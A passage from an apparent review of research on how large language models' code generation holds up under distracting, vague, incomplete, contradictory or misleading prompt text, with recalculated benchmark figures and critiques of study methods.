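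There is less evidence on look-alike code. In the 2022 ReCode experiments, Wang and colleagues found that dead code (code that never affects the result) often misled CodeGen-16B, especially when the model had to continue writing directly after it. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, but it tested them on answering questions about code rather than writing it. The questions were about long Java and COBOL files containing an irrelevant snippet. One Qwen3 reasoning model scored between 71 and 79 percent on multiple-choice COBOL questions as the files grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the longest files, scores generally fell when the snippet came at the end.

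### Stories, games and spurious constraints in contest problems

*Chain-of-Code Collapse* compares several kinds of added text on the same programming problems. Roh and colleagues took 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrite each in seven ways. Two of the rewrites reversed or altered the objective, so they required a different program. The other five were meant to leave the solution unchanged:

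- Storytelling put an adventure or similar narrative around the problem and kept the technical sections.
- Gamification turned the problem into a challenge for players or robots.
- Distracting constraints added irrelevant but realistic conditions, edge cases or jargon.
- Altered examples shuffled values or added noise to the worked examples.
- Domain shift replaced the setting, so that an array of integers might become a list of salaries.

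Nine models then wrote one program for each version. The published results range from a loss of 54.3 points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under domain shift, to a gain of 35.3 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with altered examples. Claude also lost 42.1 points with distracting constraints. Stories appear to help eight of the nine models, and the team concluded that terse problem statements may not make full use of models' abilities.

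Most of these gains disappear when the scores are recalculated from the paper's results by difficulty. With 100 problems and one answer each, every overall score should be a whole number. The original scores are, but the altered ones include 54.30 and 44.68, so they must have been counted differently, perhaps by individual tests. The original scores by difficulty imply 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems. With altered examples, Llama solved 45.5, 28.0 and 11.8 percent of these groups, or 15 + 14 + 2 = 31 problems. It originally solved 19, so the gain is 12 points instead of 35.3.

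Adding up the other results in the same way gives the number of problems solved out of 100:

| Model | Original | Story | Game | Altered examples | Distracting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 94 | 94 | 85 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 41 | 35 | 38 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 88 | 81 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 80 | 79 | 89 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 71 | 67 | 53 | 51 | 42 |
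| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 61 | 55 | 68 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54 | 48 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 34 | 40 | 35 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 22 | 28 | 31 | 17 |

On this count, two models solve more problems when stories are added, by two and three problems, and the other seven solve fewer. Only 6 of the 36 altered scores are higher than the original. The largest gain, Llama's 12 points, is about twice its standard error if the two scores are independent. Chance would produce roughly one gain of that size in 36 comparisons.

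The table omits domain shift because four of the nine domain-shift rows contain errors. Three repeat the medium and hard scores from the distracting-constraints rows, and one has percentages that are impossible given the numbers of problems. The other five models all solved far fewer problems under domain shift. The 14B DeepSeek model, for example, dropped from 88 to 54.

In one failure under domain shift, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not implement a real requirement. The original problem asks for the fewest increases of 1 that leave at least one number at or above a threshold in every run of three neighbours. The altered version describes the numbers as task priorities. The model restated the rule correctly, then wrote a program that raised every task to the threshold. For the list 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 and a threshold of 4, the program returned 13 instead of 3.

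Claude's results are odd overall. It lost at least 49 problems under every edit in the table, while the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku lost 6 with stories and none with games. Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude stopped writing comments in its code on the gamified problems, and they suggest that comments had helped it reason. That is possible, but they did not test it by asking for comments. They also describe some of Claude's programs as drastically incomplete, which could mean there was a fault in how they ran the model or extracted its answers. A repeat run would have helped to settle this.

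### Whether the added constraints are irrelevant

Distracting constraints lowered the scores of all nine models. Excluding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models solved an average of 63.6 original problems, and 49.3 with distracting constraints. Their averages with stories, games and altered examples were all between 58 and 61. The larger drop with constraints would show that models are especially bad at ignoring them only if these constraints could safely be ignored.

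The distracting constraints probably often changed the task itself. Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how well each rewrite preserved the original task, on a scale where 10 means that only the wording changed. Stories averaged 8.89, games 8.01, domain shift 7.07 and altered examples 6.71, but distracting constraints averaged only 3.82. The scoring guide describes 4 to 5 as "major logical shifts" and 1 to 3 as a change to the core task. Rewrites that deliberately reversed the objective averaged 1.83. The team reports no human check of these ratings, and a strict judge might mark down a harmless constraint, but that is unlikely to fully explain a gap of three to five points from the other edits.

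The paper's example of a distracting constraint is "input is a palindrome", meaning that the input reads the same in both directions. The paper describes such constraints as logically inert, but a promise about the input makes additional programs correct. To sum the even numbers in a palindromic list, a program can add up those in the first half, double the result, and add the middle number if there is one and it is even. This program solves the altered problem, but if the original tests include the list [1, 2, 3, 6], it returns 4 instead of 8 and fails. Every program in C(p) still works, but C(p′) also contains programs that the old tests reject. A constraint on the output, such as "return the result in sorted order", can instead make an originally correct program wrong.

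*Chain-of-Code Collapse* used Llama 3.1 8B to produce every altered problem, which adds to the doubt. In *StoryCoder*, a later study of story-writing for code problems, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) found that only 36.7 percent of the same model's rewrites followed their instructions. Their format was stricter, so the figure doesn't carry over directly.

Some constraints may even have helped. The team reports 11 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the version with distracting constraints after failing the original, and suggests that the additions made hidden assumptions explicit. If so, those additions were useful clarifications rather than distractors. However, the figure of 11 is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which Gemini failed only five of the original problems. Rescoring only the rewrites that the judge rated 8 or higher would give a much better estimate of the effect of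 irrelevant constraints.

### When a story helps

*StoryCoder* reports the strongest results in favour of stories. A model first chooses one of eight types of algorithm for the problem and a genre to suit it. It then rewrites the problem as a story with three parts: an overview of the task, the constraints, and the worked examples. A model then writes a program from the story. Jang and colleagues tested 11 models and counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed (pass@10).

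When three commercial models wrote their own stories for the problems, their average score rose from 45.7 to 50.7 percent on 175 LiveCodeBench problems and from 48.7 to 56.4 percent on 265 Codeforces problems. The average score of eight open models rose from 26.4 to 32.2 percent on LiveCodeBench and from 19.0 to 28.6 percent on Codeforces. HumanEval left less room for improvement, and GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly lower on it with stories than without.

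The open models had help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote their stories. Gemini was better at programming than any of them, and each story reflected its choice of algorithm. When three of the larger open models wrote the stories instead, the average score on LiveCodeBench was between 26.1 and 29.4 percent, compared with 26.4 without stories. On Codeforces it was between 22.3 and 23.5 percent, compared with 18.0. These comparisons are rough because the story scores leave out problems for which the story-writing model produced too few valid stories.

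Variety probably contributed to all the gains. The ten attempts used five different stories, each once alone and once with the original problem. The baseline was ten attempts at a single prompt, and the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.2, which tends to produce similar programs each time. More varied attempts tend to raise pass@10, so five versions of a prompt have an advantage over one even if none is clearer than the original. A fairer baseline would have used five plain paraphrases of the original problem.

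The form of the story seems to matter. Models scored lower on stories forced into unsuitable genres, such as legal or administrative documents, than on the normal stories, although the algorithm was chosen in the same way. Mixing parts from different stories about the same problem also lowered the scores, but they stayed above those for the original text. So a rewrite can help when it organises the requirements and plans a solution. These gains don't show that irrelevant text is useful, because adding a background story that contributes nothing is a different kind of edit.

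### Tables and other structured data

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an irrelevant table in a coding prompt. A table of a bakery's opening hours might be easier to ignore than the same facts in prose because it is visibly separate from the task, or harder to ignore because a table of numbers looks like input data. A simple test would give a model the same irrelevant facts as a paragraph, a list and a table of about equal length.

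The nearest work, *TrustDABench* (2026), is on data analysis. It includes a procedure for adding a distractor column to a table beside the column that the question is about, such as an operating-profit column next to a net-profit column. The question and the original table must still identify one correct column. If a question asks only for "the date", the procedure does not allow a second, equally plausible date column, because a model could reasonably choose it. The same rule would have improved the distracting constraints in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*.

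### Newer models and combined distractions

Larger and newer models handle padding much better than smaller and older ones, but they show no clear improvement on damaged words. Romanou and colleagues measured how far scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell under the worst edit of each kind. With padding, scores fell by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, 6.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. With word-level damage, they fell by 9.4, 7.1, 7.5, 6.5 and 9.3 points, in the same order. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. Step-by-step reasoning made only a small difference to Claude Opus 4.5, reducing its average loss under three kinds of word damage from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

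On programming tasks, the evidence across model generations is patchier. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved one fewer problem in 100 with background stories and five fewer with distracting constraints. The two open models given Shakespeare text dropped one or two points on LiveCodeBench. Weaker models often lost more, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a large exception if its results are sound. For strong models, plainly unrelated text and story settings seem to be minor problems in short coding tasks. Material that resembles a requirement or part of the solution is more likely to cause errors, and it is also the hardest kind to add without changing the task.

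Tests that add one distraction at a time may still understate the harm. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested every combination of output format, assigned persona and urgent wording. Some additions that were harmless or even helpful alone caused large drops in performance together. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models resisted this effect at both sizes tested, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better when it had to follow a structured format. A required format is an instruction rather than a distractor, but ordinary coding requests often combine a format, a persona and urgent wording.

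## Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory wording

Real requests often give a programmer too little information rather than too much. Take the instruction "Return the three highest scores, highest first." For the list [70, 95, 80, 60], the answer is [95, 80, 70]. Its wording can go wrong in three ways:

- Ambiguous wording has more than one reasonable meaning. "Return the top three scores" could mean the three highest or the first three in the list, which are [70, 95, 80].
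- Incomplete wording leaves out a requirement. "Return the three highest scores" gives no order.
- Contradictory wording makes demands that no program can meet together, as in "Return the three highest scores, highest first, in ascending order."

Leaving a requirement out of a problem description enlarges the set of correct programs, C(p). Every program that solved the seed problem still fits the description, but so do others that the original tests reject. If a description contradicts itself, then taken literally no program satisfies it, so C(p) is empty. An ambiguous description has a separate set of correct programs for each reading.

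Typing errors and synonyms usually don't make a description ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. "Retrun the three higest scores, highest first" and "Return the three largest scores, largest first" still describe only the original task, so a wrong solution to either is the model's error.

### Deliberate defects in HumanEval and MBPP

Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP. Five researchers judged 85 percent of the results natural and found the intended defect in 93 percent. The team edited the rejected ones by hand until the reviewers accepted them. Seven models then wrote programs from the altered descriptions, and the team used the original tests to check whether the programs were correct.

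One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out "triangular", a model wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input. When the description used the phrase "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model returned only the area of a triangle. Both programs count as failures, although the first is a sensible answer for a prism whose base has no stated shape.

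The HumanEval results were as follows (percent solved):

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 24.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 4.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
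| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |

Contradictions lowered scores by 33.5 to 77.5 percentage points on HumanEval and by 17.1 to 35.6 points on MBPP. The paper's summary gives the loss as 20 to 40 points, which understates the effect on HumanEval.

Scores this low suggest that the models were following the new wording. If GPT-4 had chosen at random between the original instruction and the conflicting one, its score would have fallen by about half, to 37 percent. It scored 6.7 percent, although 95 percent of its programs ran without errors, so it probably followed the conflicting instruction or tried to satisfy both most of the time. Reciting memorised solutions would have kept scores high, because the tests had not changed.

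### One missing constraint

Smaller defects do less damage. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to write up to three variants of each problem in HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, 6,573 variants in all. One variant deletes a single constraint, such as a sort order or the required output for an edge case. Another replaces precise words with vaguer ones ("sort" becomes "arrange") and may rename the function and its inputs. The third adds typos and formatting errors. A separate model judged that at least 98 percent of the vague and mistyped variants followed the instructions given to GPT-5-mini, compared with 85 to 89 percent of the variants with a deleted constraint.

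Ten models attempted every version, with these results for the deletions:

| Model | HumanEval, original (%) | HumanEval, constraint deleted (%) | Relative drop (%) | MBPP, change in points | LiveCodeBench, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.2 | 29.3 | 21 | −6.5 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.6 | 57.3 | 21 | −7.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.3 | 67.7 | 18 | −8.9 | −0.2 |
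| StarCoder2 15B | 65.9 | 51.2 | 22 | −6.8 | +1.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 72.6 | 58.5 | 19 | −8.7 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.4 | 73.2 | 14 | −10.8 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 72.0 | 61.6 | 14 | −7.2 | −0.9 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.2 | 42.1 | 18 | −8.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | 86.6 | 10 | −5.1 | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | 86.0 | 10 | −8.9 | −1.5 |

Akli and colleagues conclude that a model's size is not clearly related to its robustness. This is true of losses in points, but the relative drops on HumanEval shrink from around 20 percent for the smallest models to 10 percent for the two strongest. The pattern is weaker on MBPP, where the relative drop was 10 percent for GPT-5-mini, 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 to 22 percent for the others.

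Vague wording lowered scores by between 1.3 and 12.2 points on HumanEval and by no more than 3.2 on MBPP. Typos and formatting errors lowered HumanEval scores by at most 3.7 points, even though some of them appeared in the function's first line. Romanou and colleagues recorded near-zero scores after splitting and merging words, and the much smaller drop here adds to the suspicion that faulty test items caused their result.

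On LiveCodeBench, most scores barely changed. The team attributes this to contest problems giving the same information several times. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers" in which no two elements add up to *k*. Without the words "distinct positive", negative numbers would be allowed and there would be no smallest sum. But one of the remaining worked examples gives an answer of 18, which is correct only if the numbers are distinct and positive.

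Two other factors probably contribute. Most of the ten models solved fewer than a quarter of the original LiveCodeBench problems, so their scores had little room to fall. And many constraints in contest problems are limits on input size, which a program can often satisfy even when the prompt omits them. The paper describes all the changes on LiveCodeBench as within 2 points, but removing constraints lowered the score of GPT-5-mini, the strongest model on this suite, from 52.5 to 48.5 percent. It failed about 105 problems it had solved before and solved about 65 it had failed, a net loss of roughly three times the paired standard error.

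### When vaguer wording seems to help

Small net changes in scores can hide many changes on individual problems. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli and colleagues break down the same HumanEval and LiveCodeBench scores by problem, so the two papers report one experiment and do not independently confirm each other. Summed over the ten models, deleting a constraint turned 240 passes into failures and 47 failures into passes on HumanEval, compared with 387 and 294 on LiveCodeBench. Vague wording on LiveCodeBench turned 430 passes into failures and 411 failures into passes.

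The proposed explanation is that some words in the original description prompt a model to produce a familiar solution that doesn't fit. In one problem, roads of different lengths connect a set of cities, and the task is to find the shortest journey that visits them all. The right method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path between two cities. With the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road instead, which gave 14 on an example whose answer is 11. Without the line that limited each road's length to a billion, the model used the right method. The team suggests that this limit, together with a warning about overflow in the examples, had steered the model towards the wrong formula.

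In a second example, the task is to exchange money along a chain of countries and end up with as much of the last country's currency as possible. The model worked backwards along the chain and got 3 instead of 5. When the wording changed from "currency" to "resource" and from "countries" to "entities", it worked forwards and got the right answer. The proposed reason is that the financial vocabulary suggested working in reverse.

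The team sorted Claude Sonnet 4's 54 gains from deleted constraints by apparent cause. The deleted line seemed to have prompted the wrong way of reading the input in 21 cases and the wrong algorithm in 19. Four cases had no identifiable cause.

These explanations are plausible for single problems, but the totals don't show that deleting a misleading constraint helps more than other edits do. The paper's figures imply that typos and formatting errors, which remove no requirement, turned about 296 failures into passes on LiveCodeBench, compared with 294 for deleting a constraint. As in the ReCode experiments, almost any edit can turn a borderline failure into a pass, or the reverse.

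The team's main evidence against coincidence is that some problems improved for several models, but this overlap is close to what chance would produce. Under vague wording, 69 problems went from fail to pass for at least two models, and with a deleted constraint 27 did. If each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, the counts would have been about 58 and 31. From the problems that improved for several models, the team picked out 47 that got worse for no model, which makes the gains look more consistent than they are.

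A direct test would restore only the suspect word, try several neutral replacements, and rerun each version many times. The paper fairly describes its results as "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming". The same analysis gives firmer evidence about the effect of function names. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3 percent on HumanEval, slightly above its original score, when the edit reworded the docstring but kept the function's name. It scored 89.0 percent when the edit also renamed the function, so its whole loss under "vague wording" occurred with the name change.

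### The smallest change that breaks a model

Paul and colleagues' search method, scenario domain analysis, tries rewordings further and further from the original description until the model fails. It replaces words with their neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words used in similar contexts close together. The team used it to test Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B on 900 Java tasks.

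On average, the models first failed after two or three words were replaced, each with roughly the second- or third-closest alternative. Gemini Pro tolerated the most rewording by most measures of similarity, and all four models tolerated less on more complex tasks. These models are several generations old, so the figure of two or three words is weak evidence about current ones.

It also overstates how sensitive the models were to harmless rewording, because words that appear in similar contexts don't always mean the same thing. One of the nearest neighbours of "character" is "protagonist", which doesn't fit a task about replacing letters. Another sample description reads "Notes a Java program to replace same depending character with another character." The team deliberately allows such errors because users make mistakes too, but a programmer would also have to guess what this description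 means.

The method counts a new program as a failure if it behaves differently from the one the model wrote for the original description, even if the original program was wrong and the new one corrects it. The searches averaged only 14 or 15 model calls per task, so a chance failure rate of about one in 14 would be enough to produce a similar result.

### Repairing damaged descriptions

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, tested whether correcting poor wording before a model writes any code reduces failures. They damaged the docstrings of HumanEval problems in C++, Java and JavaScript with ReCode's ten rules, then had Magicoder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fix the grammar, spelling and typos before writing the programs.

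Repair recovered only part of the loss. The percentages below are averages over the ten rules and use ReCode's worst-case measure, with five damaged versions of each problem:

| Language | Original docstring | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 55 | 37 | 39 |
| Java | 63 | 42 | 44 |
| JavaScript | 51 | 30 | 37 |

Repair fixed more problems than these net gains suggest, but it also broke some. In Java, 7.4 percent of problems went from fail to pass and 5.8 percent from pass to fail. Typos and stray spaces were the easiest to repair. Repair helped little or not at all when the docstring had been changed by substituting synonyms or by translating it into another language and back, because the changed text was still fluent and had no obvious errors to correct.

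A stronger model might repair typos better, but no model can restore a requirement that the description no longer contains. If "highest first" is missing, the repairing model has to guess it, just as the model writing the code would.

### One set of tests, several reasonable readings

A failed test shows a weakness in the model only if a competent reader could have worked out the required behavior from the description. Some deleted details are easy to infer. One MBPP task asks for a matrix sorted "in ascending order" by the sums of its rows, and deleting that phrase hardly matters because most sorting functions use ascending order by default. Other deletions make the task ambiguous. In the incomplete prism problem, a function that takes the area of the base is as reasonable as one that takes the sides of a triangle, and the description gives no way to decide between them.

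Some original benchmark descriptions are also incomplete. Akli and colleagues trained a small model, SpecValidator, to detect defects in their altered descriptions, then ran it on 456 originals. It flagged none of the 40 from HumanEval, 33 of the 197 from MBPP and 50 of the 219 from LiveCodeBench. Three researchers read the 33 flagged MBPP descriptions and agreed that 24 were incomplete. That is 12 percent of the MBPP sample, and SpecValidator may have missed others.

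The evidence for the 50 LiveCodeBench descriptions is much weaker. Nobody reviewed them by hand, and the team relies on how often models failed on them. On average, 7.7 of the ten models failed on each flagged problem. But judging by the models' scores on the whole suite, about 7.6 fail on an ordinary LiveCodeBench problem, so the flagged ones are no harder than the rest.

Incomplete original descriptions may also explain why GPT-5-mini solved only 49.7 percent of the unaltered MBPP problems, even though strong models have otherwise saturated this benchmark. The prompts probably contained only the one-sentence description, without the three tests that MBPP normally supplies. If so, a model had to guess details such as the order of the inputs even in the unaltered problems. Ambiguity may be even more common. Akli and colleagues cite a study of automatic repair that found ambiguity worth fixing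 in 43.58 percent of benchmark descriptions.

Builders of repository benchmarks now screen tasks for unclear wording. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) prompts a model to filter out tasks that don't meet the usual assumptions: the issue makes clear what a correct solution should look like, and the tests check that solution without checking unrelated behaviour. Deliberately removing a requirement breaks the first assumption, so the model solving the task has to guess.

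A model can correctly fill a gap in a description by reading the examples carefully, following common programming conventions, or remembering the benchmark. Remembering the benchmark would make a contaminated model look unusually robust to incomplete descriptions, so a correct guess isn't always evidence of skill.

Separate tests for each reading of an ambiguous description would make scoring fairer, but they can't help with contradictory descriptions, because the best response to those is to point out the conflict.

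### Whether a model should ask

A good programmer who received a vague request would ask what it meant, so a model that guesses arguably deserves some of the blame. The function benchmarks can't test whether a model would ask, because they run whatever code it returns and give no credit for a question. They can still test whether it notices the defect. Larbi and colleagues asked their seven models to sort 300 original and 300 defective descriptions into clear and unclear ones. No model scored above 0.47 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

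Newer models did little better on a harder version of the task, which required them to classify a description as clean, vague, incomplete or mistyped. Akli and colleagues report coefficients of 0.28 for GPT-5-mini and 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4, using the better of two prompts for each. SpecValidator scored 0.75, but had the advantage of being trained on the same kinds of artificial defect. Its most common mistake was to confuse clean descriptions with incomplete ones, since a missing constraint leaves no visible trace. All these scores were calculated as if the original descriptions were clear, so a model would lose marks for correctly calling one of the 24 incomplete MBPP originals unclear.

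In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping technical terms but removing much of the detail. This leaves the agent with less information, which merely rewording an issue would not do. Agents worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user and answered only from the full issue and a list of the files that needed changing.

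All six models resolved fewer of the short issues than of the full ones. Asking questions recovered much of the loss, raising resolve rates by up to 74 percent in relative terms. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its score on the full issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 percent. The remaining gap was statistically significant for every model.

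The agents asked because the prompt required it. In a separate test, the team mixed full and short issues and told the agents that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44 percent of the short issues, compared with 81 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4's figure fell to 18 percent, and it asked needlessly on only 3 percent of the full issues. Under the same instruction, Llama asked questions on nearly every issue, including 93 percent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions. So at least one model from 2025 could usually tell when it needed more information, but it didn't reliably ask for it unless the prompt stressed the importance of asking.

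Agents also asked better questions when they explored the code first. The Claude Sonnet models did this and then asked about the behaviour the user wanted. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, sometimes about details they could have found in the code. Qwen asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they gained nearly the same amount of information by the team's measure.

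Several features of the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of asking. Vague issues written by real users contain more error messages, code snippets and steps for reproducing the bug than GPT-4o's short versions, so real requests may leave less to ask about. The simulated user was always available and could tell the model which files to edit, but many people reporting a bug wouldn't know this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 59.5 percent of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 37.9 percent of the rest, though the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

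Memory may have distorted the comparison in the other direction, making questions look less useful than they are. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in the missing details of a short issue from its own knowledge, and they suggest that this inflated its score in the runs without questions. An agent that already knows a public issue has less need to ask about it than one facing a new request in a private codebase.

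Two later projects treat asking questions as a separate skill. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents know when to ask for help, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train agents to ask better questions about incomplete software tasks.

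## False hints, comments and names

A model can safely ignore a distractor, such as the history of a bakery. A misleading description is harder to handle because it concerns the program directly and points to a wrong solution. An example is the false hint that a loop summing even numbers can stop at the first odd number.

A model can't safely ignore all hints and comments, because many of them are true. Someone who reports a bug may well know which file it is in, and a code comment may correctly explain the next line. A careful programmer checks them against the code or the examples before relying on them. Tests with false hints or comments therefore measure whether a model checks what it reads, as well as whether it can tell relevant text from irrelevant text.

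### Comments and hints in short programs

The most detailed evidence on short programs comes from tests of reading code rather than writing it. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models on 1,279 questions about short Python programs. Of the questions, 800 use machine-written programs and 479 use human solutions to LeetCode problems. In the main task, the model is given a program and an input and must predict the output.

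The added false text takes three forms. False comments appear beside loops, conditions and return statements and misdescribe them in general terms. False print messages contain similar statements, which the program displays when it runs. False hints are specific to the program and suggest a wrong result. For a function that sums the even numbers in [1, 2, 3, 6], a false comment might say that the loop has no effect, and a false hint might say that the function returns the largest even number, 6.

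Faulty test items are an unlikely explanation for the results. None of the added text changes what a function returns, and the team ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked. The table shows how five of the models did on the LeetCode questions when they answered directly, without writing out any reasoning:

| Model | Original score (%) | False comments (change in points) | False print messages (change in points) | False hints (change in points) |
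|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | −18.8 | −15.7 | −17.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8 | −7.1 | −7.9 | −32.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0 | −34.2 | −33.2 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 | −28.0 | −23.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.7 | −7.5 | −10.1 | −13.0 |

Across all 17 models, false hints lowered scores by an average of 17.8 points on these questions and 7.1 points on the machine-written programs, which are simpler. These averages hide large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell more than four times as much with hints as with comments, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell more with comments. The headline figure in *CodeCrash*, an average relative drop of 23.2 percent, is even harder to interpret because half of its weight goes to changes that contain no false statement, such as replacing names with placeholders and adding code that never runs.

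Models did much better when they worked through the program step by step. The average relative drop shrank from 19.7 to 6.2 percent with false hints and from 24.1 to 14.9 percent with false comments. It shrank less with print messages, from 23.6 to 19.6 percent. Lam and colleagues found that models often included these messages in their account of what the program did.

An instruction to ignore comments had almost no effect when the model answered directly, but it helped more when the model reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.1 percent on the LeetCode questions without false comments, 70.2 percent with them, and 82.1 percent with both the comments and the instruction. The instruction therefore recovered only about half of the loss.

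False comments and print messages mostly had little effect on reasoning models, but the effect of false hints varied widely by model. With false hints on the LeetCode questions, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6 points and QwQ-32B lost 1.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini lost 19.6 at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high setting.

The hints also made all of these models reason for longer. QwQ-32B's average rose from 1,518 to 3,713 tokens. On four of the 479 questions it wrote more than 32,000 tokens, and in one case it reached the right answer early, kept returning to the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times. The Shakespeare extracts, by contrast, shortened reasoning. Models apparently dismiss plainly irrelevant text quickly but reason for longer to resolve the conflict that a relevant falsehood creates.

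In a second task, the model is given a program's output and has to find an input that would produce it. False comments raised scores on this task by an average of 4.2 percent in relative terms. Several inputs are usually correct, so a comment that wrongly described part of the program as unimportant could lead a model to a simple input that happened to work. False hints, however, lowered scores by 20.0 percent.

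These results don't carry over directly to writing code. A model that predicts a program's output can resolve any conflict between a comment and the code by reading the code. A model that writes a function from a description has no finished program to check a false hint against, so the hint could do more harm. An agent working in a repository can run tests, which could reduce that harm.

### Missing and misleading names

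Names describe a program too, and they can be just as false as comments. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed the classes, functions and variables in existing programs in four ways, without changing what the programs did. They used numbered placeholders (var1, var2), strings of characters that look alike, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and false names, such as compute_max for a function that computes a sum. Four models then predicted the programs' outputs, with five runs per program. Averaging the published pass@1 scores over the four models gives these results (percent correct):

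| Names | ClassEval (37 programs) | LiveCodeBench (96 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Numbered placeholders | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Terms from another field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| False names | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8 | 76.3 |

False names did no more harm than meaningless ones on ClassEval, a set of longer programs built around classes, and less harm on LiveCodeBench. The look-alike strings did the most harm, probably because they make it hard to keep track of which variable is which, as they would for a human reader. The changed names therefore seem to hurt models more by making the code harder to follow than by misleading them. The samples are small, and one program on ClassEval is worth 2.7 points, so differences of two or three points there mean little.

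Le and colleagues propose that familiar names help models retrieve memorised outputs. To test this, they gave each program new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often a model still returned the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did this on nine LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, five with look-alike strings and three with false names. This error is a form of seed regression and fairly direct evidence of recall. But Llama's score on the original inputs fell by 23.8 points with look-alike strings, or about 23 programs, and four fewer cases of recall can't explain much of that drop.

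Names matter far more when the task is to say what a program is for. Obscuring them lowered GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. One program was recognisable as a Minesweeper game from its original names, but once they were obscured, GPT-4o described it line by line as a series of updates to a grid. Much of a program's purpose is recorded only in its names, so this is hardly a failure of reasoning.

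There is less evidence on names in code-writing tasks. In the experiments with vague wording, Claude Sonnet 4's HumanEval score fell only when the edit renamed the function as well as rewording its description. Other studies swap the names of two working functions, which changes what the correct program is and so counts as a redefinition.

### A wrong specification

In *SpecCoder*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false descriptions on a model writing code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, to analyse each problem under seven headings, including required behaviour, inputs and outputs, before coding. They then replaced this analysis with an altered one, left the original problem in the prompt, and had the model write the program.

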